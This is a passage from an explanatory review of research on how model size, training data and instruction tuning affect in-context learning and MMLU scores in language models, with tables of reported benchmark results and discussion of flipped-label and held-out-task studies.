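| Pythia, 1 billion | 62 | 61 |
| OPT, 350 million | 64 | 60 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 67 | 66 |
| Guessing | 45 | 45 |

The 165-million-parameter model slightly outscores a Pythia model six times its size on the simple-language tests, but only because of RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The small model scores 79% on the simplified version of RTE, and Pythia scores 50%. Without RTE, Pythia would lead by about two points. The simplified RTE scores also look noisy, since the OPT models score 50%, 71% and 57% in order of size.

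Even so, the small model does far better on simple language than the Pythia model of the same size, so some of the apparent need for more parameters comes from having to cover more language. This is also evidence that zero-shot ability doesn't always require the most diverse data, at least when the test is as narrow as the training text. But the simplified text still covered many subjects, and the small model's advantage disappeared on ordinary tests.

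Worked examples lowered the 165-million-parameter model's average score on seven of the benchmarks, from 62% with no examples to 56% with one and 54% with four. Muckatira and colleagues conclude that few-shot learning probably needs a larger model. But four examples raised the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's average only from 59% to 60%, although a Pythia model of that size can learn the labelling rule above from its prompt. A flat score on these benchmarks therefore doesn't show that a model is unable to learn from examples, because the examples may contain little that helps with the next question.

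### How far the MMLU onset has moved

Wei and colleagues reported that GPT-3 first beat chance on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, at 175 billion parameters. Recent models do so at far smaller sizes. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives an MMLU score of 53% for the smallest model in a series from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has 0.6 billion parameters and was given five examples in the prompt. Guessing would score 25%.

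So the onset in parameters has fallen about 290-fold, if one takes GPT-3's 175 billion as the starting point. The fall in training compute is much smaller. All the Qwen3 models trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which for the smallest gives

$$6 \times (0.6 \times 10^{9}) \times (36 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Training the Qwen3 model took about 40% of the compute that went into GPT-3. The Qwen3 model was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. Developers made up for most of the reduction in parameters by training on more text.

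This comparison understates how much the compute needed to reach the onset has fallen, because a model that scores 53% must have reached it well before its training ended. Models with lower scores give a better estimate. *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024) includes a 1.9-billion-parameter model that scores 38% after ordinary training on 500 billion tokens. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another model of that size, built at the Chinese video company Bilibili, in versions with and without instruction data. The table gives training compute calculated by the rule of six. The token count for Qwen2.5 is approximate, because it is inferred from the Qwen3 token count, which was twice as large according to the Qwen3 report.

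| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation study, ordinary training | 1.9 billion | 0.5 trillion | 5.7 × 10^21 | 37.7 |
| Index, no instruction data | 1.9 billion | 2.8 trillion | 3.2 × 10^22 | 46.2 |
| Index, with instruction data | 1.9 billion | 2.8 trillion | 3.2 × 10^22 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 18 trillion | 5.4 × 10^22 | 47.5 |
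| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 73.0 |

In the table, the model trained with the least compute used 1/54 as much as GPT-3, and the smallest model has 1/350 as many parameters. Both beat chance. However, if GPT-3's true threshold was just above the 13-billion-parameter model, which took 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, the threshold has fallen only about 4-fold in compute and 26-fold in parameters. Either way, it has fallen much more in parameters than in compute.

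Not all small models pass this threshold. The Qwen3 report gives Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 a score of 26%, about what guessing would give. Li and colleagues list four 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024 that score between 26% and 29%, while Llama 2, at the same size, scores 44%.

Models of the same size also acquire the ability at different points in training. Index's score stayed at about 26% for the first trillion tokens, then rose to about 33% over the next 200 billion with no change in the data mixture. Li and colleagues could not explain the jump. The 1.9-billion-parameter model in the distillation study reached 32% after fewer than 200 billion tokens and improved fairly steadily.

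Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reports that a newer small model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, scores 65% on MMMU-Pro, a test that involves images as well as text.

### How much credit the small models deserve

MMLU is a weak test of learning from a prompt, because most questions depend on knowledge from training and the five examples mainly show the format. The Qwen3 developers report no score without examples, so we can't tell how much the examples helped. The MMLU results do show that an ability on the 2022 list no longer needs a very large model. Niu and colleagues' results on random-token tasks are better evidence that a small model can learn something new from its prompt.

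Small models may also depend on large ones through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the output of a larger "teacher" model. Some developers use distillation in pretraining. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes small models for phones and laptops that were trained partly on the predictions of a 7-billion-parameter model. But the direct effect on MMLU can be small. In the distillation study, the 1.9-billion-parameter model scored 38.9% with a teacher and 37.7% without one. The gain was larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 15.7% to 19.4%.

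Qwen3's small models also depend on larger ones for training text, which includes trillions of tokens of material such as textbooks, instructions, and questions with answers generated by earlier Qwen models. The figure of 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP doesn't include the compute used to train those models and generate the text. The Qwen3 results therefore show that a model with 0.6 billion parameters can learn from its prompt, but not that developers could have produced such a model without larger ones.

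Exam-like training data raises scores too. Li and colleagues trained two copies of a partly trained model on the same mixture of text, but with 7% instruction data included in one copy's mixture. That copy scored 51% on MMLU, and the other scored 44%. This is a large difference, but even the lower score is far above chance. Nobody has published the same comparison for Qwen3. If exam-like data also added about seven points to the smallest Qwen3 model's score, that model would still score about 45% without it.

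The last concern is contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. MMLU was public before any of these small models existed, and Niu and colleagues cite a survey that found contamination of 1% to 45% across widely used benchmarks. Two revised versions of the exam don't rule it out, because neither systematically checks for overlap with training data, as *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out. On the harder of the two, MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten possible answers, the smallest Qwen3 model scores 25%, compared with 10% for the Gemma model. Contamination could account for part of that lead, but not for Pythia's results on random tokens, because those questions did not exist until Niu and colleagues generated them.

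## What do larger models do with examples that smaller ones do not?

A few-shot score reflects both task recognition and task learning, so several research groups have separated the two by changing the labels in the examples. Wrong labels should do little harm if a model uses the examples only to recognize a familiar task, but they should lead to wrong answers if it learns a rule from them. By this test, size changes how models use examples, although the model's training and the task's difficulty also matter.

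### A prompt with flipped labels

Suppose the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, and someone has swapped the labels in the examples:

> A dull, clumsy film. → positive
> Funny from start to finish. → negative
> I wanted to leave after ten minutes. → positive
> A warm and moving story. →

A model that follows its prior knowledge (what it learned in pretraining about reviews and the word "positive") answers "positive". A model that follows the examples answers "negative", because the prompt labels the one favourable review "negative" and the two hostile ones "positive".

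Testers mark the answers against the true labels, so following the flipped examples counts as an error. A model that normally gets 90% of reviews right will still score 90% if it ignores the flipped examples, and 10% if it follows them perfectly. A score near 50% is ambiguous, because the model may be guessing or following the examples about half the time.

The table shows how each kind of model would label the last review under four ways of labelling the examples.

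| Labels in the examples | Follows prior knowledge | Follows the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | positive |
| Random | positive | no consistent rule to follow |
| Flipped | positive | negative |
| "Foo" for negative, "bar" for positive | no basis for choosing | bar |

With correct labels the answers are the same, which is why an ordinary few-shot test can't tell the two apart.

### Random labels do little harm

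In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, prompts containing examples with random labels. They used up to 26 datasets and 16 examples per prompt. They count 12 models because they ran each one in two ways, predicting the label from the text and predicting the text from each possible label.

Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Some random labels are correct by chance, so a harsher test makes every label wrong. Under that test, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no examples.

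Other changes often lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most of their set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels from text. They conclude that the examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format, which is close to what task recognition would need.

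However, they ran GPT-3 and a 13-billion-parameter model on only six of the datasets, so most of their evidence comes from smaller models.

### The largest models follow flipped labels

A year later, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues extended the test to larger models in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). On six tasks, each with two possible answers, they used 16 examples of each class and flipped a growing share of the labels.

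As the share of flipped labels rose, small models' scores hardly changed, while the largest models' scores fell well below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 went from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% when every label was flipped. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed all its answers, so it followed the flipped examples most of the time. The lowest score in Google's PaLM series was 31%. GPT-3's score fell only to about the level of guessing, so Jerry Wei and colleagues class it as a "small" model despite its 175 billion parameters.

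PaLM is the best model family for comparing sizes, because its versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were trained on the same data. OpenAI did not publish the size of text-davinci-002.

Size alone was not enough to make a model follow flipped labels. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, never scored below chance on them, even at 540 billion parameters. Instruction tuning seems to have strengthened the model's reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings. But it also helped models learn labels with no relevant meaning. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the ordinary PaLM of that size by 9.6 points and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM.

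Meaningless labels are easier than flipped ones because the model has no familiar meaning to override. Larger models still handled meaningless labels better, but the size needed to do well depended on the task. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion. On a hate-speech dataset, the same improvement came between 8 and 62 billion. On four other datasets, including film reviews, even small models could beat chance with few examples.

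### Recognition stays flat while learning grows

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured recognition and learning side by side. They tested GPT-3, Meta's LLaMA and Meta's OPT, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets under three conditions:

- **Gold:** ordinary prompts with correct labels, so that the model can use both recognition and learning.
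- **Random:** the same prompts with random labels, which leaves only recognition.
- **Abstract:** labels such as 0 and 1 and no description of the task. The program drew a new assignment of numbers to classes for every prompt, so a model could succeed only by learning the assignment from the examples.

Scores with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and as the number of examples rose. Even the smallest models could recognize tasks. With eight examples, the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points, and the OPT model of the same size beat it by about 5.

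Scores with abstract labels rose steeply with model size. Small models mostly did worse with abstract labels than with random ones, and extra examples didn't help them. The largest models did much better with abstract labels than with random ones when given 32 examples. With only 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. Scores rose less steeply with size on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

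This also helps to explain Min and colleagues' result. If models below 13 billion parameters rely mostly on recognizing the task, random labels should reduce their performance only slightly. Pan and colleagues found that the reduction grows with model size.

The 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned a labelling rule over random tokens, so Pan and colleagues' stronger conclusion, that small models are "unable" to perform task learning, doesn't hold in general. The rule Pythia learned depended only on which of two tokens was present, whereas Pan and colleagues asked models to connect a new label with something like the sentiment of a whole review. Larger models can learn rules that depend on more of what the text means.

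The novelty of the abstract-label tasks is also debatable. A model that learns to write 1 after favourable reviews already learned the concept of a favourable review in pretraining and only needs to attach a new label to it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this could count as "an advanced form of 'task recognition'".

### Does the size effect hold for newer models?

The effect reappeared in Meta's Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested them on five tasks, with 16 examples per prompt, in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* As the researchers flipped more labels, the larger models' scores fell further than the smaller models', both with and without instruction tuning. The smaller models seldom scored below chance.

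More recent results suggest that smaller models have become more responsive to flipped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with up to eight examples. The detailed results are for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Here are its accuracies, in percent, on the five tasks with two possible labels:

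| Task | No examples | Eight correct examples | Eight flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4 | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| Hate speech | 66.4 | 66.8 | 53.7 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 69.2 | 64.6 | 44.7 |
| Duplicate questions | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |

Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't override the meanings of labels, partly because an "override rate" is exactly zero throughout. But this rate would be zero for any model, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can match both.

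Judged by accuracy, however, the model followed the flipped labels on film reviews about half the time. With flipped examples, the 8-billion-parameter model scored at about the level of guessing. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had ended up at roughly the same level with four times as many examples, though on a partly different set of tasks. On film reviews, the drop in accuracy was also still growing with the number of examples, from 5–10 points with one example to more than 40 with eight. The experiment doesn't show whether 32 examples would have taken the score well below 50%.

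*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test that uses false rules instead of flipped labels. Each of the 3,500 questions follows several examples that apply a made-up law of physics, history or another subject, with hints that the law is only someone's private theory. The correct response is the real answer. A model's score is the share of real answers among the responses that give either the real answer or the one the false rule implies.

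In the Qwen3 series, this share fell from 27.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 24.1% at 14 billion. Over the same range, scores on a general test of in-context learning rose from 45% to 72%. As in the 2023 results, the larger model follows misleading examples slightly more often. But the smallest model already follows them in nearly three quarters of cases, so it clearly uses its prompt. It may also lack some of the knowledge needed for the real answers, which would make the false rule its best guess.

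Recent large models differ widely on this test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real answer in 55% of such cases, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in 45%, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in 14%. Training can change the behaviour directly. When Li, Liu and colleagues trained four models on a mixture of examples that did and did not apply to the question, the share of real answers rose by an average of 9 points, and the models also got better at ordinary in-context learning. The tendency to follow examples still seems to grow with size within a series, but it isn't a reliable sign of how large a model is.

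### Why size might change the use of examples

Shi and colleagues propose that small models use only the most important features, while large ones also use minor features and noise. They prove this for a very simple transformer that predicts a number from a list of numbers. Its size is r, the number of independent directions in the input it can use. The best small model uses the r directions along which the inputs vary most.

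Now compare it with a larger model that uses r′ directions, on a task for which the first r are sufficient. If the models trained on long prompts, the larger one has an extra loss of approximately

$$\frac{r' - r}{M}\,(S + \sigma^2)$$

where M is the number of examples in the prompt, S is the strength of the true signal and σ² is the amount of random error in the labels. With 16 examples, eight extra directions add half of S + σ² to the loss. The penalty shrinks as examples are added. And if the task depends on a direction that the small model ignores, the larger model may do better.

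This explains why random label errors could harm larger models more, but not how models behave when every label is flipped. In the simple transformer, the prediction is proportional to the labels in the prompt, so reversing the sign of every label reverses the prediction at any model size. A small language model instead keeps giving the answer it learned in pretraining.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in pretraining, where tasks compete for a limited number of neurons. In their simplified model, a network with room for N features learns the N with the highest utility. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature helps on that task.

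For example, suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%, and that successive features of each have values of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. Multiplying these values by each task's share of the data gives the common task's features utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's first feature a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features uses them all for the common task, while one with room for five also learns the rare task's first feature. More training on the same mixture wouldn't change the ranking.

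In experiments by Huang and colleagues, larger networks also retained more of what they learned about a rare task. Small networks learned a little from a batch of the task, then lost it as training on common tasks changed the same weights. Larger networks had already learned the common tasks well, so training on those tasks changed their weights less between batches of the rare task.

Huang and colleagues inserted two invented tasks, a comparison and a form of addition, into the pretraining text of OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were written in arbitrary tokens and appeared at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks when they appeared rarely, and these models also succeeded on cases held out of training. Training updates from ordinary text interfered with those for the comparison task in the 20-million-parameter model, but almost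 not at all in the 1-billion-parameter model.

These models learned the tasks in their weights, so the experiment doesn't directly test learning from a prompt. The result may still apply to prompts if ordinary text seldom rewards a model for overriding a word's usual meaning. Overriding it would then be a rare task, which small models would tend to lose. This account also implies that data could substitute for size, and Huang and colleagues suggest that making a task more frequent in the training data may be more efficient than enlarging the model.

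Task recognition and task learning may also compete. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning was worse where the competition was stronger. They adaptively combined two small models and outperformed a larger one with more than twice the parameters. The two abilities also seem to use different attention heads. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) places the heads for task learning in earlier layers than those for task recognition.

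### Learning unfamiliar tasks from a hundred examples

The label experiments mostly use familiar tasks under new names. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) used nine artificial tasks that depend much less on prior knowledge, such as deciding whether a string of digits has an even number of zeros or whether a series of moves solves a maze. It tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE with 0 to 100 examples and several prompt styles, producing 1.89 million predictions per model.

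The models generally did better with more examples, and they needed many. On seven of the nine tasks, average accuracy was highest with 50 or 100 examples. On one maze task, average accuracy without instructions rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100. Part of that gain came from learning the answer format, because guessing between the two answers would score about 50% and de Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors. With enough examples, replacing the instructions with random words made little difference.

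Success on one task poorly predicted success on another. The models averaged 94% at finding a fixed pattern in a string but only 63% at checking a route through a maze, although the same simple kind of machine can do both. At calculating a vending machine's final balance, the best average was 16%, and more examples hardly helped. Conventional methods such as decision trees beat the best average on three of the five tasks where de Wynter tried them, but these methods were trained on 2,000 examples.

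Accuracy also fell when the test cases came from a different distribution than the examples, and it kept falling as the difference grew. Chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model write out steps before answering, gave the best average accuracy on four tasks. But under these shifts their accuracy declined more than three times as steeply as with prompts that only gave examples, though this varied widely between tasks and models. A model that had learned the underlying rule should not be so sensitive to the choice of test cases. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but not a robust form of it.

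The differences between the four models narrowed as the number of examples rose, so more examples may make up for some of a model's weaknesses. The study can't show that size causes those weaknesses, because the models also differ in design and training data. It also leaves out reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps by default. De Wynter expects them to score higher on these tasks but to remain sensitive to shifts in the data.

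## When does training on instructions carry over to unseen tasks?

Researchers can test whether diverse data are necessary more directly with instruction tuning than with pretraining. In instruction tuning, developers further train a pretrained model on many tasks phrased as instructions, each with a correct response. Because they choose the tasks, they can vary how many they use and then test the model on a kind of task they left out. An early, influential study found that instruction tuning improved performance on unseen tasks only in very large models. Later studies found improvements in far smaller models, partly by using more tasks.

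### The held-out-cluster test

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, started from a pretrained version of Google's LaMDA with 137 billion parameters. They collected 62 existing datasets and wrote ten templates for each, which turned the items into instructions such as "Please translate this sentence to French". Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review rather than judge one. They tuned the model on these instructions and called the result FLAN. The tuning took 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 250 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of the number used in pretraining.

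The researchers grouped the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). For each cluster they tested, they tuned a separate FLAN model on the datasets in the other clusters, then gave it the new tasks with no worked examples. When they tested natural language inference, they also left out the paraphrase datasets because the two tasks are so alike.

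Holding out every dataset for a task is stricter than holding out just one, because the model could otherwise train on another dataset for the same task. But this controls only the tuning data, and the pretraining text may still contain examples of the task. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, point out that many websites are lists of trivia questions with answers.

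FLAN beat GPT-3's zero-shot score on 20 of 25 datasets, using the template that worked best on separate validation data. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) lists zero-shot scores on 15 of the tasks, and tuning raised the model's average on these from 52.5% to 62.3%. Tuning did little for tasks that already consist of finishing a sentence or paragraph. FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven such tasks.

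Training on many tasks doesn't explain the gain by itself. Wei, Bosma and colleagues tuned one model on inputs and outputs with no instructions, and another on inputs preceded only by the task and dataset names. Both did much worse than FLAN on task clusters held out of training.

### FLAN's gains appeared only in the larger models

The same researchers then repeated the tuning at five sizes: 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. They used about 40 tasks and held out inference, commonsense reasoning, and factual questions that the model had to answer from memory. Tuning substantially improved performance on the held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened it at 8 billion and below. This result is the source of the 68-billion-parameter onset for instruction tuning in the 2022 survey of emergent abilities. They tested no model between 8 and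 68 billion parameters, so the true onset could have been anywhere in that range.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues suggested that learning 40 tasks might fill a small model's capacity and so make it worse at everything else. A larger model would have capacity left over, and could also learn the general skill of following instructions. They offered this as one possible explanation and did not test it. An introductory text, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), still teaches the result and the explanation.

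They also varied the range of training tasks by adding the other seven clusters one at a time, with the same three held out. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and did not appear to level off by the seventh. The number of datasets grew along with the number of clusters, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the improvement came from the variety of tasks or the number of datasets.

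### Smaller models that did gain

Sanh, Webson and colleagues reported the first contrary result almost immediately. They tuned T5, a Google model in which one half of the network processes the input and the other half generates the output. Their main model, T0, has 11 billion parameters and was trained on 39 datasets. They kept inference, sentence completion, word senses and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to) out of the training data. Tuning improved the model on all 11 held-out datasets, and T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of them with a sixteenth of the parameters. Tuning also improved a 3-billion-parameter version.

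The capacity explanation has trouble with this. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on about as many tasks as FLAN's 8-billion one and still got better at others. Sanh and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the disagreement:

- **Pretraining:** T5 first learned to fill in missing stretches of text, and only afterwards to predict the next token.
- **Prompts:** T0's were more varied. They came from 36 contributors, whom the researchers had encouraged to be creative. One casts the model as a website administrator who must decide whether to merge two questions.

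They left a full investigation to later work, but they have some evidence for the second reason. Training with an average of 5.7 prompts per dataset instead of one raised the median score on eight of the 11 held-out datasets. Increasing the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55 also raised the median score each time on all five of the held-out datasets they compared.

OPT-IML is a closer match to FLAN, because Meta's OPT models, like LaMDA, learn by next-token prediction alone. Iyer and colleagues tuned OPT at 30 and 175 billion parameters, and both sizes gained more than 20 points on average on tasks from the FLAN study. They report no sign of the sudden onset seen in FLAN. This is limited evidence against such an onset, because both models are much larger than the ones that FLAN's tuning harmed.

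Their 1.3-billion-parameter model is more relevant. Instruction tuning raised its zero-shot score on the MMLU exam from 23.5%, about what guessing would give, to 34.9%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, its score fell from 27.9% to 26.5%. So an ordinary next-token predictor of this size can gain from instruction tuning, though unevenly. This is a less strict test of carryover to unseen tasks, because the model trained on all 1,991 tasks in the collection, including those that Iyer and colleagues held out in their main experiments.

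### Trading tasks for parameters

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) provides the best data for estimating how many training tasks a small model would need to match a larger one. It contains 1,616 tasks of 76 types, and each task has a written definition. Wang, Mishra and colleagues tuned T5 models on up to 757 English tasks and tested them on 119 tasks of types they had held out. The score measures how far an answer overlaps with the reference answer, from 0 to 100, and copying the answer from a worked example gets 28.5. By default the prompts held a definition and two worked examples, so these are few-shot results.

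Scores rose linearly with the logarithm of both the number of tasks and the number of parameters. T5-Large, with about 770 million parameters, scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, nearly matching the 48.4 that the 3-billion-parameter T5 scored after training on 128.

The 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.3 with the full set of tasks, which gives a rough exchange rate. The points gained from each doubling are

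$$\text{tasks: } \frac{54.3 - 48.4}{\log_2(757/128)} \approx 2.3 \qquad \text{parameters: } \frac{54.3 - 48.0}{\log_2(3/0.77)} \approx 3.2$$

The 11-billion-parameter model scored 62.0. If each doubling of the number of tasks added 2.3 points, the 3-billion-parameter model would need about ten times as many tasks, or more than 7,000, to catch up. This extrapolates from very few data points, but it shows how quickly the number of tasks needed rises.

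Extra examples of the same tasks are no substitute. Wang, Mishra and colleagues found that scores stopped improving at 64 examples per task.

The trend continues in larger models. Iyer and colleagues tuned the 30-billion-parameter OPT on 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tasks, each set containing the smaller ones. Training on more tasks improved performance on types of task the model had never trained on, and on new tasks of familiar types. Performance on the training tasks stayed the same.

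In 2022, Chung and colleagues introduced Google's Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM, which were trained on 1,836 tasks. The table shows few-shot scores, in percent, that Iyer and colleagues list for these models and for their own, before and after instruction tuning.

| Model | Parameters | MMLU before | MMLU after | BIG-Bench Hard before | BIG-Bench Hard after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 25.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 | 26.5 |
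| OPT | 30 billion | 26.1 | 43.2 | 28.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT | 175 billion | 34.2 | 47.1 | 30.2 | 35.7 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 25.9 | 54.9 | 29.5 | 45.3 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 55.1 | 59.6 | 37.4 | 47.5 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 71.3 | 73.5 | 49.1 | 57.9 |

Among the three Google models, the smallest gains the most, the reverse of what happened with FLAN a year earlier. After tuning, the 11-billion-parameter T5 does as well on MMLU as the untuned 62-billion-parameter PaLM. T5's gain is probably overstated, though, because its pretraining consisted mostly of filling gaps in text. This made it bad at continuing a prompt, so its score before tuning understates its ability.

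Pretraining also matters. The tuned T5 beats the tuned 175-billion-parameter OPT on both tests, and Iyer and colleagues note that T5 was pretrained on 1 trillion tokens and OPT on 180 billion.

### Variety matters more than the number of tasks

A collection with many tasks can still be narrow. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) compared zero-shot MMLU scores for the same 3-billion-parameter T5 model tuned on different public collections. The model scored 35.6% after tuning on Super-NaturalInstructions, which has about 1,600 tasks, and 41.4% after tuning on the original FLAN collection, which has only 62. It scored 50.3% with a combination of these and other sources, totaling 1,836 tasks, but only 41.7% without the tasks the researchers had made by swapping inputs and outputs.

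The tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions all follow one format, and models trained on one format can do worse on others. Wang, Mishra and colleagues trained one 3-billion-parameter model on prompts with only a task definition, and another on prompts with only two examples. The first scored 45.0 when tested with definitions and 36.4 with two examples. The second scored 49.3 with two examples but 22.4 with definitions, which is lower than the score from copying an answer from an example. T0 scored 32.3 on the same benchmark, barely above the untuned T5's 30.2, and the researchers suspect that T0's training prompts were too different in style from the benchmark's. So a model may carry its training over to new tasks and still fail when a request is worded in an unfamiliar way.

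Artificial tasks allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can hold the total amount of data fixed. In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained a small six-layer transformer to apply a given rule for replacing letters in a string. The model could apply new rules only after training on several hundred distinct ones. Models trained only on a very restricted type of rule, such as rules where every letter repeats many times, failed on less restricted rules. Mixing several restricted types helped if there were enough rules. An earlier study, *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), also found that adding instructions helped more than adding examples of each.

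Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on 50,000 algebra problems, each of which gives a rule for the model to apply. When the same number of problems covered more distinct rules, the model got better at applying rules it hadn't seen, even though it trained on fewer problems per rule.

### Where the exchange stops

Longpre and colleagues varied both model size and the number of training tasks, so their results can test the capacity explanation. They tuned T5 models of five sizes, up to 11 billion parameters, on sets of 8 to 1,836 tasks. Scores on MMLU, which they had held out of training, rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tasks. The four larger models were still improving at 1,836 tasks, but T5-Small, which has fewer than 100 million parameters, reached its best score with a smaller set.

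Tasks seem to compete for a model's capacity. Performance on tasks included in every training set peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined, though less in larger models. The FLAN paper's explanation that capacity can run out may therefore be right, but in these experiments it ran out in models about a hundredth of the size that paper discussed, and with many times more tasks.

Evidence from 2025 is consistent with a limit well below 8 billion parameters. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model kept improving as the researchers raised the number of selected instructions from 10,000 to 20,000 and then to 50,000. The test, AlpacaEval, rates answers to general requests and doesn't hold out any type of task, so the result is evidence about the model's capacity but doesn't show transfer to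 unseen tasks.

*CLASS-IT* (2025) covers much smaller models, trained on an amount of text closer to what a child encounters. Instruction tuning helped these models somewhat when they were then fine-tuned on a specific task, but it did not clearly help in zero-shot tests. *CLASS-IT* suggests that limited data and compute may be holding such models back. However, its zero-shot tests covered grammar and factual knowledge, so they depended less on following instructions than the tests in the other studies did.

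The results suggest that training on varied tasks can make up for a several-fold difference in size, roughly between 1 and 10 billion parameters. Below 100 million parameters, adding tasks eventually stops helping. At the upper end of the range, it becomes impractical because every further gain requires multiplying the number of tasks. Public collections were already running short of new tasks in 2022. Longpre and colleagues estimate that their own collection includes 94% of the tasks in OPT-IML. Instruction tuning also can't supply everything that a larger model learns in pretraining. After tuning on the same 1,836 tasks, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM still scores 19 points higher on MMLU than the 11-billion-parameter T5.

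### How much of the gain is better prompting?

Instruction tuning may also look more powerful than it is because untuned models are sensitive to a prompt's wording. One example is the 175-billion-parameter OPT on Story Cloze, a test of choosing the right ending for a short story. With a prompt adopted from the GPT-3 study, where researchers had refined the wording for best performance, the untuned model scored 82.9% and the tuned model 83.3%, a gain of 0.4 points. On average across prompts that volunteers wrote for T0's prompt collection, the untuned model scored 57.0% and the tuned model 95.0%, a gain of 38 points.

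The same pattern held more broadly, across 14 tasks with the refined prompts. Tuning raised this model's zero-shot average from 61.4% to 68.2%, but with up to 32 worked examples in the prompt, it raised the average only from 69.9% to 70.3%. On these tasks, a good prompt and some examples gave the untuned model most of the benefit of tuning.

### Do emergent abilities reduce to in-context learning?

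Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, argue from this overlap that apparent emergent abilities in general are a combination of in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge. They ran over 1,000 experiments on 22 tasks, using 18 models with 60 million to 175 billion parameters.

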